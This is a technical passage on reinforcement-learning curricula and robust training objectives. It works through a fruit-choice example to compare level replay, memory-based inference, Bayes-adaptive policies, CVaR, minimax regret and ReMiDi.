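The curriculum they study is Robust Prioritized Level Replay. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the original version, which records the levels an agent has played and more often replays those from which the agent seems to have most to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robust version, which has a generator that produces random levels and a buffer that stores up to K of them.

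At the start of each episode, the algorithm replays a stored level with probability p and otherwise tries a fresh one. The agent plays a fresh level once and the algorithm scores it, but the agent's network doesn't learn from the episode. The algorithm then adds the level to the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new level has a higher score.

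If the algorithm replays a level, it draws one from the buffer with probability

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C.

P_S depends on the scores. In the fruit experiment, the algorithm ranks the levels by score and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), where a smaller β concentrates replays on the few highest-scoring levels. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the level's last replay, which keeps scores from getting too old, and ρ sets the balance between P_S and P_C. The agent plays the chosen level, its network learns from the episode, and the level gets a new score.

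The score estimates regret in one of two ways. Positive value loss measures how much better each step of the episode went than the agent's own prediction of its future return, counts steps that went worse as zero, and averages over the steps. MaxMC subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. Both were still standard in 2026, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*.

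Training on fresh levels pulls the agent towards policies that suit typical random levels. Learning only from replayed levels gives a theoretical guarantee that the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches equilibrium. In the setup of Jiang and colleagues, the generator draws fresh levels from the ground-truth distribution, but this doesn't keep training realistic, because the agent learns only from replays. The training distribution P(θ) therefore consists entirely of levels that the algorithm has selected twice, once for the buffer and again for replay.

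Replay can concentrate heavily on a few levels. With the fruit experiment's settings of β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the formula above gives the top-ranked level about 61 percent of replays and the second about 6 percent, until a new score changes the ranking. At any moment, the proportion of training episodes in which the apple is correct can therefore depend on the hidden fruit in just those few levels.

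An engineer also can't work out the shift in advance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that the same curriculum rule can produce different training distributions for different learners, because each update depends on what the agent has just done.

### Why the training frequencies keep moving

Suppose an agent in the fruit task has learned always to eat the banana. It has no regret on levels where the banana is correct, but where the apple is correct it earns 0 instead of 3, so its regret is 3. A curriculum that favors high-regret levels therefore replays apple levels, which raises the training value of q. Once q passes 10/13, the agent does better by switching to the apple. Its regret is then 0 on apple levels and 10 on banana levels, so the curriculum replays banana levels and q falls until the agent switches back. This cycle doesn't depend on the true value of q. The only value at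 which the agent has no reason to switch is 10/13, where both fruits give the same expected reward.

The cycle doesn't end on its own because the regret is irreducible. A policy that can't tell the two kinds of level apart can't be right on both, so some level always has high regret even though the agent has nothing more to learn from it. Beukman and colleagues gave the name regret stagnation to a related phenomenon, in which a curriculum keeps sampling high-regret levels after the agent can no longer improve on them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues discuss this phenomenon, and in their experiments with randomly generated physics tasks, Prioritized Level Replay kept giving high priority to levels in the most complex setting even though the agent rarely solved them. They did not establish that the regret there was irreducible, and deterioration in the agent's network may also have been responsible.

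This account assumes that the curriculum measures true regret, but the estimates can rank the levels in the opposite order. Suppose the agent that always eats the banana predicts a return of 3, the correct average at q = 0.7. On a banana level it earns 10, far more than predicted, so the level gets a high positive value loss although its true regret is zero. On an apple level it earns nothing, less than predicted, so the score is close to zero although the true regret is 3. MaxMC has a similar flaw, since a banana level that once gave a return of 10 keeps a high score as long as the agent can't tell it is on a banana level. When the outcome depends on luck, both estimates favour levels where the agent was lucky and the prize is large.

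Such estimates may also explain why the uncorrected curriculum trained the racing car on less ice than plain randomization did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks had higher estimated regret because returns on them are higher.

### The Stochastic Fruit Choice experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested these predictions in a version of the fruit task built on the computer game NetHack. A level has up to eight rooms, and the agent must kick down a locked door to move between rooms. Each door takes a random number of kicks to open, and kicking a wall by mistake reduces the agent's health and can eventually kill it. In the last room, the agent has to eat one of the two fruits. The episode ends when it does so, or after 250 steps. The only reward comes from eating the correct fruit, so an untrained agent in a long level almost never receives any, and practising on levels with few rooms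 first helps.

With q set to 0.7, the banana is the right choice. Agents trained for 200 million steps with each of three methods, in ten runs per method. Domain randomization drew every level from the ground-truth distribution. Robust Prioritized Level Replay controlled both the rooms and the correct fruit. The third method used the same curriculum but redrew the correct fruit from the ground-truth distribution, so the curriculum controlled only the rooms. In this task, SAMPLR is equivalent to the third method because the hidden fruit affects nothing until the final reward.

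The uncorrected curriculum had the lowest return. The proportion of apple levels in its training varied widely, and its agents never learned to eat the banana consistently. When the correct fruit was drawn from the true distribution, the proportion stayed near 0.7 while the number of rooms grew during training. Those agents learned to eat the banana whenever they completed a level, and they could handle more rooms at test time than agents from the other two methods.

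Domain randomization also did badly, with an average return of about 1.0 out of a possible 3.0, even though its frequencies were correct. An agent that reaches the last room earns at least 2.1 on average whichever fruit it prefers, so this agent ate a fruit in fewer than half of its episodes, mainly because it had trouble getting through the doors. Correct frequencies were not enough without a curriculum, and the curriculum did harm when it also controlled the hidden fruit.

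Eating the wrong fruit can't fully explain the uncorrected curriculum's low score. An agent that always reached the fruit and ate the apple would earn 2.1, more than domain randomization achieved. The uncorrected curriculum did worse than domain randomization, so its agents must also have failed to complete many levels. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the swings, which kept changing the right answer during training and made the whole task harder to learn. The shift therefore did damage both through the wrong frequencies and through these changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Jiang's thesis presents the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

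They also ran the task with q at 0.5 and 0.3. The harm from the uncorrected curriculum shrank as q moved further from 10/13, which they attribute to the larger shift needed to change the best choice. The training proportion has to rise by only 0.07 from 0.7, but by 0.47 from 0.3. Eating the wrong fruit, however, loses more reward as q falls, from 0.9 per episode at q = 0.7 to 6.1 at q = 0.3. If their explanation is right, the agents must have switched to the apple so much less often that this outweighed the larger loss from each mistake. All three values of q lie below the threshold, so the experiment did not cover worlds in which the apple is the better choice. With a true q of 0.9, for instance, a curriculum that moved the proportion below 0.77 would teach the agent to eat the banana, so it would earn 1.0 per episode instead of 2.7.

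## Does it help if the policy can infer the parameters while it runs?

The fruit task is an extreme case, because nothing the agent sees before the last room depends on which fruit is correct. On a road or with a parcel, the agent's own movements usually give some evidence about θ, so a policy that uses this evidence may make up for training on the wrong frequencies. This depends on how much the evidence reveals and whether it arrives before the decisions that need it.

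### Policies with memory

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example of what memory can do. The system's state is a single number x, which a controller should keep near zero. At each step x becomes ax + u, where u is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a push, the size of x grows by 10 percent per step in both cases, and x also changes sign at each step if a is −1.1.

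A linear controller without memory sets u = kx, which multiplies x by a + k at each step. x shrinks only if k is between −2.1 and −0.1 when a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a is −1.1, so no single k works for both. But a controller that remembers the previous value of x can stabilize both systems without estimating a, by setting u to −0.21 times that value. Consecutive values have the same sign in one system and opposite signs in the other, so u always reduces the size of the next value. Starting from 1, the size of x goes to 1.1, 1.00, 0.87 and 0.75 in both systems.

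Neural-network policies can use longer histories. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a recurrent policy to move an object along a line and bring it nearly to rest at a target. The object couldn't move backwards, so the policy couldn't correct an overshoot. In each episode, the simulator chose new random values for the object's drag and its response to acceleration, and hid both from the policy. With one step of history, the policy couldn't estimate the object's speed. With two steps, it could estimate the speed but not how the object would respond, and it often overshot. With four or more steps, it reached the target in over 95 percent of episodes.

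### Estimating the parameters from recent motion

Engineers can also train a separate network to estimate the hidden parameters. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early version for legged robots, rapid motor adaptation, which was developed for a 12-kilogram robot dog. Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy receives eight numbers that summarise 17 true values, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each motor. A real robot has no access to these values, so in the second stage an adaptation module learns to reproduce the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the weights of both stay fixed.

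The module's training data came from robots that walked using the module's own estimates. These estimates were poor at first, so the data included stumbling, which would have been missing if the robots had always walked well.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation, changing the parameters about once a second on average. The robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of episodes, compared with 62.4 percent for an ordinary randomized policy and 76.2 percent for a policy that received the true eight numbers. Estimating the 17 physical values directly gave 56.5 percent, worse than the ordinary randomized policy, which estimates nothing. Different combinations of physical values can have the same effect on the robot's motion, so recovering each value is harder than the task requires.

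More recent work compares ways of training the estimator. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. The box's mass and two friction coefficients varied, and its centre of mass also varied in a harder version. One policy had no memory and received only the current observation, which included its last action. The other policies also received an estimate that a recurrent network computed from recent transitions.

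The researchers trained this estimator in three ways: to recover the true parameters, to help a second network predict the next state, or to reduce the policy's own training loss. They trained each version three times and tested it on the real arm with four boxes on three surfaces, with five attempts per combination. The average success rates on the real arm were:

| Policy | Mass and friction vary | Centre of mass also varies |
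|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator trained to recover the parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained on the policy's loss | 78% | 31% |

Only the estimator trained to predict the next state clearly helped in both versions. One of the three policies with the last type of estimator never learned the harder task, even in simulation, which lowered that type's average. Recovering the true parameters again brought little benefit. Iannotta and colleagues found larger gains on a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass all varied. There the best estimator raised the average return from −575 to −382, about the same as the −384 of a policy given the true values.

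These experiments test each condition equally often, so they measure how well a policy performs across a range of conditions, but not whether its decisions are best when some conditions are much more common than others.

An estimator that relies on the robot's motion has no data until the robot moves. *Phys2Real* (2025) addresses this by using a vision-language model to estimate an object's physical properties, then refining the estimates as the robot handles the object.

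### Weighing a test against its cost

The estimators of Iannotta and colleagues return a single best guess, but the uncertainty around the guess can matter too. In the Bayes-adaptive view, the policy carries a belief, which is a probability for every possible θ given the history so far. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, set out the formal version. The belief starts as the distribution from which the tasks come. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

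b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ).

If the reward also depends on θ, its probability is another factor in the belief update. The state and the belief together contain all the information relevant to the future, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, with a far larger state. This is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its solution is the Bayes-optimal policy.

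The best policy under uncertainty takes a test action only if the information is expected to gain more in the time left than the test loses. Suppose a fifth of roads are slippery throughout and the rest are dry. Taking a bend fast earns 1 point on a dry road and loses 10 on a slippery one. Taking it slowly earns nothing and reveals nothing. A brake test loses 1 point and shows which kind of road it is. With one bend left, the test isn't worthwhile, because the information gains only 0.8 points on average. With eight bends left, it gains 6.4 on average, so the car should do the test. The best policy can therefore include an action that a driver who already knew the road's condition would never take.

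The training distribution also affects whether the policy learns to test the road. If 90 percent of the training roads were slippery, the test would be worth only 0.8 points over eight bends, and the policy would learn to skip it. On real roads it would then drive slowly to the end and earn nothing, whereas testing would have earned 5.4 points on average. Without the test, it would also never get the evidence to correct its estimate.

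Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact Bayes-adaptive problem hopelessly intractable for most interesting tasks, so practical methods approximate it. RL², an earlier method, gives the policy a recurrent network and relies on its memory to adapt. variBAD adds an explicit representation of uncertainty, according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its recurrent network turns the history into a probability distribution over a short code for the task. During training, a second network learns to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode from that code, including those still to come. The policy receives the distribution, so it can act differently when the estimate is uncertain.

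Zintgraf and colleagues tested variBAD on a grid in which the agent had to find a hidden goal. The agent had 15 steps per episode and kept its memory between episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible squares systematically and, from the second episode on, performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. A common shortcut, in which the agent repeatedly guesses a location and goes straight there, took six episodes. The training and test tasks came from the same distribution, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when the agent starts with a wrong belief about how often each task occurs.

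### Fully observed tasks with too few training levels

A policy may need to act under uncertainty even when no parameters are hidden. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo it visits. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy. In new zoos, it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 percent of the time, looking through the windows is better.

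Nothing in this task is hidden, since the robot can see the map. But the robot doesn't learn from the training zoos how to read every possible map, so several ways of reading a new one remain consistent with its experience. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable problem that results from the agent's lack of knowledge. Each episode takes place in a world drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, weighted by how probable each is, and the agent isn't told which. If these probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return in deployment.

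This has the same mathematical form as domain randomization, with P(θ) representing what the designer still doesn't know. Training on more zoos would reduce this uncertainty, but a robot in a new zoo has to act under whatever uncertainty remains.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested an image-labelling game in which an agent keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent repeats the same wrong label indefinitely, because a single answer was enough for every training image. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent has 20 guesses. An agent that repeats the first label loses 8 points on average. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses and moves to the next most likely label loses 0.5. The best agent without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and loses about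 1.7. Memory therefore helps even when the current observation in principle contains the answer.

For games too complex for exact beliefs, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP did better than a standard agent on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent did worse on new mazes after training than before, but LEEP did not. The researchers describe four policies as a crude approximation to the full range of possible worlds.

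### How quickly the training distribution stops mattering

A policy that infers θ uses the training distribution as its initial belief. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biased training distribution would therefore bias a Bayes-adaptive agent's estimates too. In their icy-road example, one can calculate how long the bias lasts.

If the starting belief about a road's ice rate is Beta(α, β) and the car has crossed n tiles, k of them icy, the updated belief is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), and the expected ice rate is

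(α + k) / (α + β + n).

(Jiang and colleagues use the same rule in SAMPLR's belief model.) The starting belief counts as if the car had already crossed α + β tiles, α of them icy. The true distribution, Beta(1, 15), is worth 16 imaginary tiles with one icy. Suppose a curriculum concentrated on icy roads, so that training followed Beta(4, 4), which is worth eight imaginary tiles with four icy. The two beliefs give these estimates of the ice rate:

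| Tiles crossed | Icy tiles | True belief, Beta(1, 15) | Biased belief, Beta(4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

After 4 icy tiles in 10, the biased estimate is closer to the raw proportion, but 0.19 is the better estimate. Only about 1 road in 2,100 has an ice rate of 40 percent or more, so the road is more likely a less icy one with an unlucky run of tiles. After 100 tiles, the evidence outweighs both starting beliefs, and the estimates differ by only 5 percentage points. The difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tiles observed.

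The harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose that crossing a dry tile fast earns 1 point, crossing an icy one fast loses 10, and driving slowly earns nothing but still shows whether the tile was icy. Driving fast is then worthwhile if the chance of ice is below 1/11, about 9 percent. A car with the true belief drives fast from the start. A car with the biased belief needs more than 36 dry tiles in a row before it speeds up, and it gives up a point on each of them, so on a 30-tile road it never speeds up.

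General theory also shows that long episodes help. Chen and colleagues proved bounds for uniform domain randomization, where the real environment is one of M candidate simulators and an episode lasts H steps, and Fickinger and colleagues tightened them. If the candidates behave differently enough for the policy to tell them apart, the total loss compared with knowing the right one grows at most in proportion to M³ log(MH). With ten candidates, lengthening an episode from 100 to 10,000 steps raises this bound by only about two thirds, so the bound on the average loss per step becomes much smaller. If the candidates are hard to tell apart, the bound on total loss grows roughly with the square root of H.

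A wrong starting belief does more harm in short episodes. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws one possible world from its belief and takes the best action for it. The paper proves that starting from the wrong belief reduces total reward over H steps by at most 2H² · TV · B. TV is the total variation distance between the wrong and correct starting beliefs (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap), and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions.

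Since a mistake can lose at most B per step, or HB in total, the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). For ten steps, that threshold is 0.05, but the TV distance between Beta(1, 15) and Beta(4, 4) is about 0.93. The bound is a worst case, so a large distance doesn't prove that the loss is large. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

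### Evidence that comes too late

Inference works best when the policy can collect evidence easily, early and safely. The robot dog does this by walking. Kumar and colleagues had it cross an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. In one recorded run, it began to slip after about two seconds. The module's estimate changed, the robot recovered its gait, and the estimate continued to reflect a slippery surface as the robot walked on. The robot crossed the sheet in 90 percent of runs.

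However, the robot adapted after it slipped, which worked because it could survive a slip. Kumar and colleagues report that larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on a staircase, sometimes made it fall. A car taking a bend at speed may crash the first time it skids, before the policy can adapt. The policy's speed on entering the bend therefore depends on what it learned in training about how common ice is. Ferguson and Law's task was similar, since the policy had to learn how the object responded before it reached the target.

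On the pendulum, Iannotta and colleagues found that estimators using the 30 most recent transitions usually did slightly worse than those using 10. They attribute this to the start of the episode, when the longer window takes more steps to fill and the policy has to act on incomplete information.

Even with a complete history, the policy may be unable to predict the next parameter value. After a car has crossed 100 tiles, 40 of them icy, its estimate of the ice rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, but the chance that the next tile is icy is still 35 percent. The car can choose the right speed for that risk, but it can't steer around the ice because it doesn't know which tiles are icy.

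If the history reveals nothing about θ before the decision, memory can't help. In the fruit task, the belief about θ in the last room is the same as at the start of the episode, so a policy that learned to eat the apple at q = 0.8 still eats it at q = 0.7, however much memory it has.

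## Does training for the worst case protect the policy?

Where memory can't help, engineers can choose a training objective that depends less on the frequencies, or not at all. Robust objectives score a policy by its performance under unfavourable conditions, and researchers use four main kinds. On the fruit task, most of them reduce return somewhat at the true frequencies.

If the policy eats the apple with probability x, it earns 3x on average on apple levels and 10(1 − x) on banana levels. At the true q of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal policy always eats the banana (x = 0) and earns 3.0.

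### Worst-case return

The simplest robust objective is the return on the worst level:

max over π of min over θ of J(π, θ).

The engineer has to specify which levels are possible, but not how common they are. Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an imaginary adversary who knows the policy and picks the level where it performs worst.

In the fruit task, the worst-case return is the smaller of 3x and 10(1 − x). Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the worst-case return is highest where they are equal, at x = 10/13. The policy then earns 30/13, about 2.31, on both kinds of level and therefore at any value of q. It eats the apple, the less valuable fruit, about three times in four, because even an agent that always eats the right fruit earns little on an apple level. At q = 0.7, this policy earns 0.69 less per episode than one that always eats the banana.

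*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory for problems in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action). Without further assumptions, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. The best policy may also need memory, as it did for the prize that never moves, because the first attempt can show which action leads to a reward.

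Researchers usually make such problems tractable by assuming rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately at each state. At least one optimal policy then needs no memory. A robot's load stays the same along its route, but a rectangular adversary can make it heavy at one point and light at the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, reports Iyengar's result that, under the strictest form of the assumption, the adversary does equally well whether it must keep its choices for the whole episode or can change them at every step. The tractable model therefore treats an unknown constant like a parameter that keeps changing, and inferring the constant doesn't improve the policy's worst case.

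### The worst fraction of levels

A milder objective is the average return over the worst fraction ε of levels. Its name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

max over π of E_{θ∼P}[J(π, θ) | J(π, θ) is in the lowest fraction ε].

This objective requires a distribution P and a value for ε. *EPOpt* (2016) uses it as a softer form of worst-case training. It draws simulated models from a source distribution, runs the policy in each, and trains only on the runs whose return is at or below the ε-percentile. Learning was unstable when this filter was applied with a small ε from the beginning. EPOpt can also update the source distribution with data from the target system, which goes beyond zero-shot transfer.

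Suppose ε is 0.5 and the engineer supplies the correct q of 0.7. If x is below 10/13, apple levels have the lower return. They make up 70 percent of all levels, so they fill the whole worst half, and the CVaR is 3x. If x is above 10/13, the worst half consists of the banana levels (30 percent of the total) and some apple levels (20 percent), which gives

(0.3 × 10(1 − x) + 0.2 × 3x) / 0.5 = 6 − 4.8x.

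The first expression rises with x and the second falls, so the best choice is x = 10/13. This is the same policy as for worst-case return, even though the engineer supplied the true frequencies.

Averaging over the worst fraction ε of levels (CVaR) is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the frequency of any level by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can raise the share of apple levels from 0.7 to 1 or lower it to 0.4, and this range includes the threshold of 10/13. The policy returns to always eating the banana only if ε is above 0.91, where CVaR is almost the plain average.

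EPOpt ranks individual runs, which gives yet another answer. An agent that always eats the apple fails in 30 percent of runs and earns 3 in the others, so its worst half of runs averages 0.2 × 3 / 0.5 = 1.2. An agent that always eats the banana fails in 70 percent of runs, so its worst half averages zero. The best policy under this objective is to always eat the apple, which earns 2.1 on average over all runs.

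Researchers also use CVaR to test policies. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the policy ten times on each, pick the worst few percent, and run the policy again on those to measure its success rate. This is a demanding test of skill, but it suits tasks in which one policy can solve every level. On the fruit task, the Bayes-optimal policy would score zero on the worst 70 percent of levels, because it fails on every apple level.

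### Minimax regret

An adversary that minimises return may choose levels that no policy can solve, such as a maze whose goal is walled off, and the agent learns nothing from them. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing the policy with what was achievable:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ).

Training for minimax regret still requires the engineer to specify only the possible levels, but it also needs the best achievable return on each one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects three training objectives to an older theory of decisions made without any knowledge of probabilities. Uniform domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case return to Wald's maximin rule, and minimax regret to a rule that Savage proposed.

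PAIRED trains three networks. An adversary designs a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist, the policy that engineers will deploy, learns to reduce it. An impossible level earns the adversary no reward, since both agents fail.

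Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the lowest return from a success and the highest return from a failure exceeds the range of returns within either category. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has a smaller regret, so minimax regret prefers it.

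The first condition fails in the fruit task, because no policy can succeed on both kinds of level. The regret is 3(1 − x) on apple levels and 10x on banana levels. These are equal when 3 − 3x = 10x, so x = 3/13, and the regret is 30/13 on both. At q = 0.7, the policy earns

0.7 × 3 × 3/13 + 0.3 × 10 × 10/13 = 2.79.

This is only 0.21 less than the best possible, but the difference can be much larger. In the earlier example, crossing a dry tile fast earns 1 point, crossing an icy one fast loses 10, and driving slowly earns nothing. A car that drives fast with probability y has a regret of 1 − y on a dry tile and 10y on an icy one, so its maximum regret is smallest when y = 1/11. On a tile with a 1 in 16 chance of ice, always driving fast earns 0.31 on average, while the minimax-regret car earns 0.03 and the worst-case car, which never drives fast, earns nothing.

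### The worst distribution near an estimate

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning starts from an estimated distribution and guards against errors in it:

max over π of min over P in U of E_{θ∼P}[J(π, θ)].

Here U is a set of distributions around the estimate, and the engineer has to choose its size. Many papers instead draw the set around one simulator's transition probabilities, so the objective becomes the worst-case return over a carefully shaped set. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this approach as a remedy for policies that fail when the deployed environment differs slightly from the simulator. According to *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small set gives high returns near the estimate but little protection, while a large one leads to pessimism that can slow or destabilise learning.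 Its method therefore enlarges the set gradually during training.

In the fruit task, suppose the engineer estimates q at 0.7 and lets the adversary pick any value from 0.65 to 0.75. If x is below 10/13, the return falls as q rises, so the adversary picks 0.75. The policy then earns 2.25x + 2.5(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 2.5 at x = 0. If x is above 10/13, the adversary picks 0.65, and the policy earns less than 2.31. The best worst-case policy is therefore x = 0, which means always eating the banana, and it earns 3.0 at the true q.

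When the range widens to 0.6–0.8, the adversary picks 0.8 for x below 10/13, and the policy's return is 2.4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 0.4x, which increases with x. Above 10/13, the adversary switches to 0.6 and the return falls. The best choice is therefore x = 10/13, which also maximizes worst-case return. Widening the range further does not change this choice. The policy thus stays Bayes-optimal until the range reaches the threshold, then jumps to the worst-case choice.

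An engineer can narrow the range with data. If 70 percent of 170 observed real levels are apple levels, the upper end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval is just below 10/13.

The fruit task is easy to analyse because the hidden fruit affects only one step, so only its frequency matters. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for longer tasks. If the transition probabilities are redrawn at random, independently at every step, and the agent never observes them, only their average affects the return, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust one. This reduction fails for a payload that is drawn at random once and then stays fixed. Finding the best policy is then intractable in general, even with two possible models whose frequencies are known exactly.

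| Objective | What the engineer specifies | Chance of eating the apple | Average return at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | The true distribution | 0 | 3.0 |
| Worst-case return | The possible levels | 10/13 | 2.31 |
| CVaR over the worst 50% of levels | A distribution and a fraction | 10/13 | 2.31 |
| Minimax regret | The possible levels (training also needs the best return on each) | 3/13 | 2.79 |
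| Distributionally robust, q from 0.65 to 0.75 | An estimate and a margin | 0 | 3.0 |
| Distributionally robust, q from 0.6 to 0.8 | An estimate and a margin | 10/13 | 2.31 |

### Regret that no policy can remove

Irreducible regret is the regret that remains for the best policy that acts only on its history. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that this regret is zero if one action is best in every situation consistent with the history. A driver who can't tell whether a road is dry or slightly damp loses nothing if the same speed is best on both. The regret is positive when no single action is best in all the possible situations, as in the last room of the fruit task.

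*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a policy's expected regret under a distribution of levels equals its shortfall from the best policy for that distribution plus the irreducible regret. In the fruit task at q = 0.7, always eating the banana has an expected regret of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, the lowest possible. The minimax-regret policy has an expected regret of 2.31, so its shortfall is 0.21.

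Training can remove only the shortfall, but the adversary in minimax regret maximizes total regret, which includes the irreducible part. In the fruit task, the irreducible regret at any q is the smaller of 3q and 10(1 − q), which is largest at q = 10/13. The adversary therefore settles on this mix of levels, whatever the real frequencies are.

### How learning stagnates

This preference can also stop the agent from learning unrelated skills. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a curriculum that can offer two kinds of maze. In a T-maze, the goal is at one end of the crossbar, and the agent can't see which. It gets +1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing at random earns 0 on average, against 1 for an agent that knows the answer, so the regret is 1 and can't go lower. In an ordinary maze,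 reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so the regret is never more than 0.9. The adversary therefore offers only T-mazes, half with the goal on each side. The agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, although doing so would not make it worse at T-mazes.

The fruit task can produce the same failure. Suppose some levels have only a chest to open, worth 2 points. Their regret is at most 2, below the 2.31 that remains on every fruit level, so an ideal regret-maximising curriculum leaves them out. The resulting policy may never open a chest and still be optimal under minimax regret, which depends only on the level where a policy's regret is highest.

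Beukman and colleagues point out that a curriculum that leaves out such levels also breaks Jiang and colleagues' assumption that training covers every level possible in deployment.

### ReMiDi

Beukman and colleagues refine the objective with a method called ReMiDi, which trains in rounds. The first round is ordinary minimax-regret training. The method then fixes the policy's behaviour for every history that can arise on the levels the adversary used. In the next round, a new adversary chooses among the remaining levels, and the agent learns only what to do after histories that could not have arisen on the earlier levels. In theory, the rounds continue until the adversaries have used every level.

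Each new round provably leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. The final policy is therefore still a minimax-regret policy, and has also learned the easier skills. With fruit and chest levels, the first round would teach the agent to eat the apple 3 times in 13, and the second would teach it to open chests.

The fruit choice itself doesn't change, so the agent still earns 2.79 instead of 3.0 at q = 0.7. Beukman and colleagues show that their policy acts like a Bayesian agent whose initial belief is the adversary's distribution of levels. In the fruit task, it acts as if q were 10/13.

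In the experiments, ReMiDi kept several buffers of levels and ran Robust Prioritized Level Replay on each in turn, for a fixed number of steps. It rejected any level that the agent couldn't distinguish from levels in an earlier buffer. The comparison method was ordinary Robust Prioritized Level Replay with one buffer. In the maze experiments, the score was the exact regret and not an estimate. With ten training runs per method, the results were:

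- On the T-maze problem, the ordinary curriculum trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes only at first and did much better.
- In a second maze experiment, the curriculum could blindfold the agent, and the ordinary version did so almost every time. Its agent still solved many of the test mazes, but ReMiDi's solved more.
- In the lever game, one of 64 levers is correct. If the answer is visible, the agent gains or loses 1 point. If it is hidden, the stakes are ten times larger, so random guessing has a regret of about 19.7, against at most 2 when the answer is visible. Both agents were right about 1 time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agent was always right, while the other agent failed because it had hardly ever seen such levels.
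- In the simulated robot tasks, some levels asked the robot to walk despite disturbances and others to guess an unobservable action for a large reward or penalty. On walking without disturbances, ReMiDi scored 257 with the four-legged "Ant" and the ordinary curriculum scored −50. On the other three robots, the scores were 321 against −19, 193 against 67, and 344 against 126.

Training for worst-case return instead of regret did no better than the ordinary curriculum on the Ant (−49), because it also chose mainly the guessing levels.

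Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret, so the results show how bad the problem can be but not how often it occurs. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given history could have arisen on earlier levels. They could do this exactly in their environments, but a realistic simulator would probably need a learned model.

### Why common benchmarks hide the problem

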